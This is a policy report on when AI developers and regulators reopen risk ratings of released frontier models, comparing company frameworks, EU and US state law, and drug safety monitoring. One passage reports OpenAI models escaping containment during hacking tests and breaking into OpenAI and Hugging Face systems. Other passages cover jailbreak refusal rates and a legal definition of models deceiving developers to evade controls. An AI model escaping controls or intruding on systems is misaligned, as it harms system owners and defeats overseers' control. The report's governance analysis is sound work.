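# Reopening the risk classification of deployed AI models

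## What does it mean to reopen a deployed model's risk classification?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They use the results to assign the model a risk classification, or rating, a level of danger that determines which safeguards it must have. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model's abilities. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests and add safeguards outside it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and restricted access.

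Reopening a deployed model's risk rating means starting a formal review of whether the rating is still right. The review may leave the rating unchanged. If it raises or lowers the rating, that change is called a re-rating. A rating can become outdated even if the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, because it reflects what the developer knew on one date. After that date, users find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, programmers build better software around it, and attackers learn to get past its safeguards.

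The idea of reopening a model's risk rating is about as old as the ratings. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that developers should repeat their risk assessments after release and update a model's safeguards if it turned out to belong at a different risk level. They wanted developers to do this when "significant" new information came to light, but that word leaves mostly open which information should trigger a reassessment.

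### One developer's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company rates its models in three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which a higher rating applies. Roughly, a model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no real precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, while a Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets,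 while a Critical model might find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

These thresholds are described in words, and no test measures them directly. OpenAI therefore decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached one. An internal group of company leaders then weighs the model's scores with other information, including how far the group trusts the tests, and makes a recommendation to top management. The rating is a judgement, so it can be wrong even when every score is right. The risk of a wrong rating depends largely on the safety margin, the distance between a model's measured ability and the capability threshold above it. A model far below High can still be rated correctly despite a good deal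 of testing error, but one with the same rating just below High may cross the threshold after a small improvement in how people use it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates how a developer combines several test results to classify a model's risk. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers could have been in the training data, OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these results together that Astra was Critical, the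 first model it had placed at that level.

### Four ways a rating goes out of date

A model's risk rating and the decision to release it based on that rating depend on the tests, guesses about what software users will use and how much effort they will put in, the safeguards, and how well the rest of the world can defend itself. Any of these can change while the model's weights stay the same.

A risk classification may need to be reopened because a test result behind it was wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, on September 3. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because a misconfiguration had spoiled the earlier runs. It also added results from updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Neither change affected the risk classification. But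 a misconfigured hacking test would have looked much the same from outside, and a classification based on it would have been wrong from the first day.

**Users' software and effort.** The same weights can look harmless in one set-up and dangerous in another, because a test records only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Users may get more out of it through better elicitation or scaffolding. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, with methods such as careful prompting, further training or more computing time per task. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Suppose a model completes a certain kind of break-in on 5% of tries, and its testers allow it one try. A program that runs 50 independent tries and can recognise a success will get through about 92% of the time, because the chance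 that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Real tries are seldom independent, since a model that fails one way tends to fail that way again, so the true gain would usually be smaller.

OpenAI tries to anticipate this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolding it has. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world, and it is hard to predict how far users will exceed that bound. In a literature review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judged methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the systems around them. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The developer can also change what users are able to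 do with a model by letting customers train it further or by publishing its weights.

**The safeguards.** Attackers keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards after its release. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI reported in September 2026, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. On a separate fixed set of attacks, OpenAI expected the older models to refuse less often because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to beat those older models. OpenAI ran these attacks on the model without the filters that guard it in normal use, so they overstate how exposed Sol is in practice. The two comparisons are evidence that newer attacks get past an older model, but they don't show how much Sol's defences have weakened since its release, because neither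 measures Sol before and after.

**The world's defences.** A model that can exploit a flaw is less dangerous once someone has fixed the flaw. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Their fixes will stop that particular attack, but Astra will still be able to look for other vulnerabilities. Anderljung and colleagues argued more generally that individual models may become less risky as society gets better at managing what AI can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before the ability to attack them becomes widely available. If defenders don't use this period well, the world will be more vulnerable to the same model than its raters may have assumed.

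How much this drift affects a model's rating depends on how the developer words the threshold. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so that baseline stays fixed. But its cyber thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, and a target considered hardened in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2027.

### From a signal to new safeguards

People often treat four steps as one when they talk about a model turning out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. First, someone notices a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed risk strongly enough to justify checking, but does not prove it. Second, the developer or a regulator reopens the rating. Third, it may re-rate the model. Fourth, it acts on the change, for example by adding filters, narrowing access or withdrawing the model. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that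 obliges someone to reopen the rating when a signal meets it. Without a trigger, whoever receives the signal can choose not to reopen the rating.

OpenAI treated suspicion, rating and action as separate steps when it assessed Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. It had not decided that Astra was Critical, but according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On August 18 it was still calling the evidence preliminary. OpenAI rated Astra on September 1 and released it two days later, with tighter access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Astra had not yet been released in August, so this was a first rating rather than a reopened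 one. The case is still relevant to released models because it shows a developer adding protections before it had settled the rating.

Any of the steps can also happen without the next. A review may confirm the existing rating. A developer may re-rate a model but be able to do little in response. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a developer may only be able to change the terms of access while the model has not yet spread, for instance because customers reach it through the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can run the model without the new safeguards.

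### A failed safeguard and a wrong rating

A safeguard failure doesn't necessarily mean that a model's risk rating was wrong. Suppose a user tricks a model into answering a question about pathogens that it should have refused. The rating was wrong if the answer gave the user more help than the developer assumed the model could give. If the developer had already rated the model High for biology, it may have expected such an answer from the model without safeguards. A capability rating can also be too low even when every safeguard works as designed. For example, a security firm with full permission might connect a model to new tools and find that it can break into systems its developer thought it couldn't.

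OpenAI covers a model's capabilities and its safeguards in separate reports. Its High and Critical levels depend only on capability, so a broken filter undermines the decision to release the model but doesn't change its level. The scheme that Anderljung and colleagues sketched instead rates how dangerous the model is in use, from no severe risk to severe risk that nobody can reliably mitigate, so a broken safeguard could change the rating.

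A single incident can bear on both questions. In 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI later said they had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded to this containment failure by pausing some training for two weeks and hardening its research environment. It treated the suspicion about Astra, which had no part in the incident, as a separate development. But breaking into another company's systems is also evidence of what the models can do, so a developer that only fixes containment leaves the question of their ability unanswered.

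Ratings can go down as well as up. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without being sure that the model needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model had not passed the relevant threshold. (Anthropic's original policy used "AI Safety Level" as the name for the required protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version effective from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of notes on the levels.) Anderljung and colleagues likewise proposed that a model with uncertain risks could move to "no severe risk" after perhaps 12 months of monitoring if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared.

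A rating that stays too high has drawbacks. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it warned users that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

### Why drug regulation is the comparison

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it in clinical trials, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. Even careful trials miss some risks. They include too few people to reveal a harm that affects one patient in many thousands, and most end too soon to detect a harm that takes years to develop. Investigators often exclude pregnant women, frail people and patients who take several other medicines. Once the drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it to many of these people,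 sometimes for conditions the trials didn't cover. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. Much of it comes from unsolicited reports by doctors, patients and companies that a harm followed use of the drug. Such a report is weak evidence because the patient might have fallen ill anyway.

When the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can require a drug's maker to run further studies or change the label, including by adding a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US label. It can also restrict who gets the drug. For example, pharmacies may dispense isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, only to patients enrolled in a special programme. The FDA can ask the maker to withdraw the drug and, if the maker refuses, begin proceedings to revoke the approval. It can also relax these measures, as it did in 2016 when it removed the boxed warning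 from varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The comparison suits AI models because a pill, like a model's weights, stays the same while knowledge about it changes, and because regulators have left a long record of which signals they pursued and what resulted. It fits less well in that patients do not usually make a drug more powerful by learning to use it better, and most drug harms are accidents, whereas someone who misuses a model may be trying to cause harm and hide it. Drug regulators do have some experience with deliberate misuse. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to take it off the market after people who abused it had moved from snorting it to injecting it.

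## What do company policies and laws require after a model is released?

A statute gives the FDA the power to make a company study an approved drug again. By contrast, for most of the short history of AI risk ratings, developers had to re-examine a released model only if their own safety policies required it, and they wrote, interpreted and could rewrite those policies. Laws have begun to add requirements. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

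Company policies and laws describe in detail how to assess a new model before release. They are much less detailed about when anyone must reopen the risk rating of a model already released, and their wording often leaves that decision to the developer.

### Anthropic's move from elicitation gains to a calendar

Anthropic once had a rule for models that become more dangerous while their weights stay the same. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic ran short preliminary checks on new models and, "as needed", on existing ones to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if it improved on automated tests as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both the computing power used in training and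 improvements in algorithms. It also met the standard once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompting and scaffolding, had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of how much these methods had improved. The executive in charge of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order comprehensive testing when a model met neither condition.

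In comprehensive testing, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless widely accessible enhancement methods made surprising advances. Its testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast how much results would rise with better elicitation before the next round of testing. Testing and the decision that followed should "ideally" take about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not show that it was, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The model would then need stronger safeguards or equivalent stopgaps, such as blocking some responses. If those failed too, Anthropic had to replace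 it with a weaker model.

The rule was less strict than it looks. Anthropic compared each model with the last one to go through comprehensive testing, so an old model might look weak beside a newer, recently tested one. The wording is unclear about whether each released model had its own six-month deadline or whether testing the newest model reset the deadline for all of them. The words "as needed" also let Anthropic decide which existing models to check.

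The interval was originally three months. Anthropic explained the change to six in an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it concluded that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it write out its reasoning first. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Its argument for more time is reasonable, since a hurried test that misses half of what a model can do is of little use. But Anthropic could report that the tests were late only because it had set a fixed deadline.

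Anthropic dropped the elicitation rule when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. For each model, the report must include test results, other relevant evidence and the safeguards in place, though Anthropic may group similar models together. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant capability thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers the others in a separate section.

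Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis of a model in only two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis. Both cases involve new models, so the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish anything before the next Risk Report if outsiders build a much better scaffold for a model released last year, or if someone uses that model in an attack nobody had thought it capable of.

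New evidence about an old model might wait about seven months for a public assessment. Each report covers the state of affairs on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the evidence arrives the day after that date, Anthropic could publish the current report 30 days later without mentioning it, and the next one six months after that. Anthropic can move faster, and version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause development or deployment whenever it thinks it should.

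The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. The trust can ask for an outside review of any report. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic must disclose each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

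The rewrite improved the policy by adding a promise of a regular public report on every released model, which version 2.2 lacked. But it also weakened what Anthropic must do when it is unsure how capable a model is. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the new version, it promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, or better ones. For higher levels of ability, the company's leaders weigh the argument, decide, and publish their reasons.

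### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI works under two documents. The better known, the *Preparedness Framework*, contains less about released models. It defines the High and Critical levels, several of which a model can reach in more than one way. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies as High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations, and as Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In biology, a model can reach Critical without an expert user if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat on its own.

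For AI self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. The model might have been in use for some time before anyone could confirm that it met this condition.

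OpenAI's framework covers an existing model again when OpenAI changes the model's deployment conditions so much that the reports behind the original decision no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features, all of which OpenAI does itself. When outsiders find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, OpenAI promises only to watch for new techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". This commits OpenAI to keeping its tests current, but not clearly to retesting models that passed the old ones.

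OpenAI makes a firmer commitment on safeguards. If it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient, but it sets no deadline. It also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a sudden change in its understanding of a model's safety. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that weighs test results, makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments, but it is unclear whether it would publish a review that confirmed an old model's rating.

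The company's second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), has firmer triggers and describes how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. When OpenAI announced it in May, the company said the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The new document's tiers for biological and cyber risk repeat the older framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word. But it covers smaller disasters, counting a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

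For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating its report on the model, "as appropriate", if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules.

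Two of these exemptions could excuse OpenAI from looking at the very models whose ratings are going out of date. One depends on whether a model's capabilities have "materially changed", which could mean only what training put into the weights or also what users have since learned to get out of them. The other depends on the release of a stronger model, which does not make the older one any safer if customers can still use it. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed, but it does not have to.

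According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. After release, OpenAI relies on blocking safeguards and monitoring to catch misuse and misbehaviour.

The *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, and promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold to rate Astra.

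### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind has also moved away from a fixed interval. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The third version, from September 2025, provides for regular testing but sets no interval. When a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, DeepMind writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. After release, DeepMind decides for itself whether to reassess the model. It may update the safety case if its monitoring suggests that it should, and a company governance body reviews any material changes.

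METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of a dozen developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include plans to test models during training, before release and after release. A plan to test after release is still much weaker than a trigger, which would tie the test to a date or an event.

### The argument over flexibility

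Developers want discretion for several reasons, some of which come from experience. When Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024, it explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that tests chosen early might miss new risks or set off alarms too soon. It also dropped rules requiring testers to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and to show a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, because the science could not support such exact figures. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite by pointing to competition, arguing that if a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

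Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that one of the original aims was to create a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had promised not to train a more capable model without certain safeguards would have a strong reason to build them in time. Anthropic hopes to keep some of that pressure by setting public goals and grading itself on them, but it does not commit to stopping if it misses them.

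Critics answered that outsiders had relied on the binding version. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying people should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions, and described flexibility as the new text's basic design principle. GovAI was more favourable, because it thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also valued the Risk Reports for the information they would make public. But it noted that the reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own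 policies.

OpenAI's critics have complained more about vague thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that a model could give human hackers an enormous boost before it "automates" anything. It also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work. Such vagueness makes it harder to reopen a classification, because someone with new evidence about an old model cannot easily show that the model meets the threshold.

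The same critique contains an argument in the developers' favor. As long as customers reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, and small cases of misuse will probably come to light before large ones. If that is right, a developer can reasonably wait for misuse to occur before reconsidering a model's rating, provided it notices the small cases and treats them as evidence about the rating.

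I think the developers make a good case about how to test, but a weaker one about when to start a review. Anthropic had trouble with fixed test designs, fixed safety margins and a three-month cycle. A rule could require a review when a certain kind of evidence appears without prescribing any of these. It would still be a burden, because people find new jailbreaks all the time and a company that had to review its ratings after each one would be reviewing them almost constantly.

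Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not rely on developers' goodwill alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

### The European Union

The closest thing to a risk rating in law is the AI Act's class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

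The Commission can also put a model into the class later, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise it. The panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the class. The experts must give reasons but need not prove the risk, so they can use an alert to report what drug regulators would call a signal. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission "may" then demand documents or evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

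A provider that wants a designated model removed from the class can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. Nobody has a corresponding right to make the Commission consider adding a model.

The most capable models pass the computing limit anyway, so their classification is seldom in doubt and matters less than the duties it brings. The Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, sets out the details, and providers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

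The European triggers in OpenAI's governance framework come from the Code, which gives a longer list of examples. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples include changes to the model, serious incidents, access to additional tools, more computing time per task, and developments that undermine the validity of the original tests. The last example comes closest to requiring an update when outsiders find better ways to elicit a model's capabilities. The provider still judges whether its grounds are reasonable and whether its justification has been materially weakened. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with the exemptions that OpenAI lists. The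 public may see only a summary of these reports.

Signatories must also keep monitoring their models after release and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be brief, but further reports must follow at least every four weeks, with a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident report does not reopen a rating by itself, but a provider that has just reported a death to the AI Office will find it hard to argue that its earlier risk assessment needs no review.

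### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state does not rate models itself but, in effect, makes the commitments each developer chooses legally binding. The framework must explain how the developer sets and applies its capability thresholds, and what would lead it to revise the framework. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

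So it matters which document a company files. OpenAI's framework for California, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, requires the company to update reports on released models only if those models are subject to European law. This may make little practical difference while OpenAI sells the same models in California and Europe. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

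Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An unmodified model needs no new report, even if people have since learned to do more with it. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

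Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A university laboratory's finding that a released model can do something its developer had ruled out would probably not count if nobody had yet been harmed.

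Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

### Calendar triggers and event triggers

A calendar trigger prompts a reassessment even if nobody has noticed a problem, but it may come months late. An event trigger can prompt one immediately, but only if someone notices the event and accepts that it meets the condition. The table includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force, for comparison.

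| Text | Set by the calendar | Set by events | Who decides whether to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Full testing after six months of accumulated elicitation methods | A gain equal to 4× effective compute; an order from the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report on all public models every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a riskier internal one; none for new evidence about an old model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
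| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | None for individual released models | A significant change in deployment by OpenAI; reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A decision every six months on updating reports for the most capable models, with exemptions | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined (EU models) | OpenAI |
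| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Regular testing, with no fixed interval | Monitoring that suggests the safety case needs updating | DeepMind, with a governance body for material changes |
| EU AI Act | None; a provider may seek removal from the class after six months | Passing the computing limit; an alert from the scientific panel, which the Commission may act on | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | A materially undermined justification; serious incidents, reportable in 2 to 15 days | The provider, supervised by the AI Office |
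| California, SB 53 | Yearly review of the framework; regular summaries of risk from internal use | A new or substantially modified model; critical safety incidents, reportable in 15 days or 24 hours | The developer, under its own published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Safety incidents, reportable in 72 hours | The developer, overseen by a state office |

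## How do drug regulators decide that a noisy signal deserves a review?

AI policies and laws mostly leave it to the developer to judge whether new evidence justifies reviewing a released model. Drug regulators make that kind of judgement every week, using evidence that is plentiful but weak. In 2025, EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, received 1,765,581 reports about medicines already on sale, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Regulators can't open a formal review for each report or wait for proof, so they sort signals in stages. The early stages are quick and take little effort, while the later ones take months.

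### From report to recommendation in Europe

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the European procedure. It covers signals of new harms and of new aspects of known ones, so a known side effect counts if it turns out to be more frequent or severe than people thought, or to affect a different group of patients.

Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and at national authorities first look for pairings of a drug and a harm that stand out. They use computer-generated summaries for each active substance, produced every one, three or six months depending on how much is known about the drug and how many people take it. The statistics behind these summaries miss some harms, so EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that are often caused by medicines. Staff give reports of these conditions special attention regardless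 of the statistics, according to EMA's page *Signal management*.

Whoever finds a signal then validates it by checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. They check whether the drug's label already mentions the harm, remove duplicate reports and read the cases. A case is more persuasive if the harm began after the patient took the drug, eased when they stopped and came back when they started again, with no other obvious cause. Staff also consider whether higher doses go with more harm and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism. A pairing of drug and harm can fail validation even if it stands out statistically, or pass without standing out if the cases are good enough.

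A designated reviewer then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm the signal. For medicines authorised across the EU, the reviewer is a member of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA committee responsible for drug safety. For nationally authorised medicines, it is usually a lead country. Confirmation is the nearest equivalent to reopening an AI model's rating, because it puts the signal before the committee without implying that the drug caused the harm. The reviewer can decline if the evidence is weak, if another procedure already covers the problem, or if an earlier review examined it and little has changed since, but must give EMA and the committee reasons. If a signal concerns several reviewers, only one needs to confirm it.

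PRAC then decides how urgent the signal is. It considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen if they stopped. If it wants a full assessment, it usually gives the company two months to supply data, then takes about two more to assess the data, though it can set other deadlines or ask for another round. Including the 30 days to confirm the signal and the wait for a committee meeting, one round takes roughly half a year.

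After assessing a signal, PRAC may recommend a change to the label, a letter to doctors, a new study, an inspection of the company, or a wider review of whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. It may instead recommend only routine monitoring. EMA publishes these recommendations and a running list of every signal the committee has discussed.

Urgent problems take a faster route. A company should notify regulators within three working days if it finds a safety issue that could have a major effect on patients or on the drug's balance of benefit and risk. EMA asks companies not to use this route for less urgent matters, because they would overload it. Regulators can also take protective measures before they finish an assessment, much as OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra before settling the model's rating.

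These deadlines apply only after someone has noticed a problem. The reviewer's 30 days start on receipt of a validated signal, and the company's three days start once it has established that the issue is urgent. EMA partly fills this gap by recommending that everyone who monitors the database check it at least every six months.

EMA also has some evidence on who finds signals. From February 2018, companies selling drugs on a pilot list had to screen EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of signals that needed further analysis. By the end of 2025, they had sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid, and one reached PRAC. In 2025 alone, PRAC received 60 signals that regulators had validated. The comparison is unfair to the companies, since the pilot covered a limited number of substances and they could report signals in other ways, such as by applying to change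 a label. But the pilot's results give little reason to rely on companies' notifications alone. The EU ended the pilot in 2025. Companies must still monitor the database, as EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains, but they now handle most validated signals through their own procedures and periodic reports.

### The FDA's route

The US system follows a similar sequence but sets fewer deadlines for the middle steps. Companies send the FDA nearly two million reports a year, and the public sends several hundred thousand more directly (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). A company has 15 days to forward a report of a harm that is both serious and missing from the drug's label.

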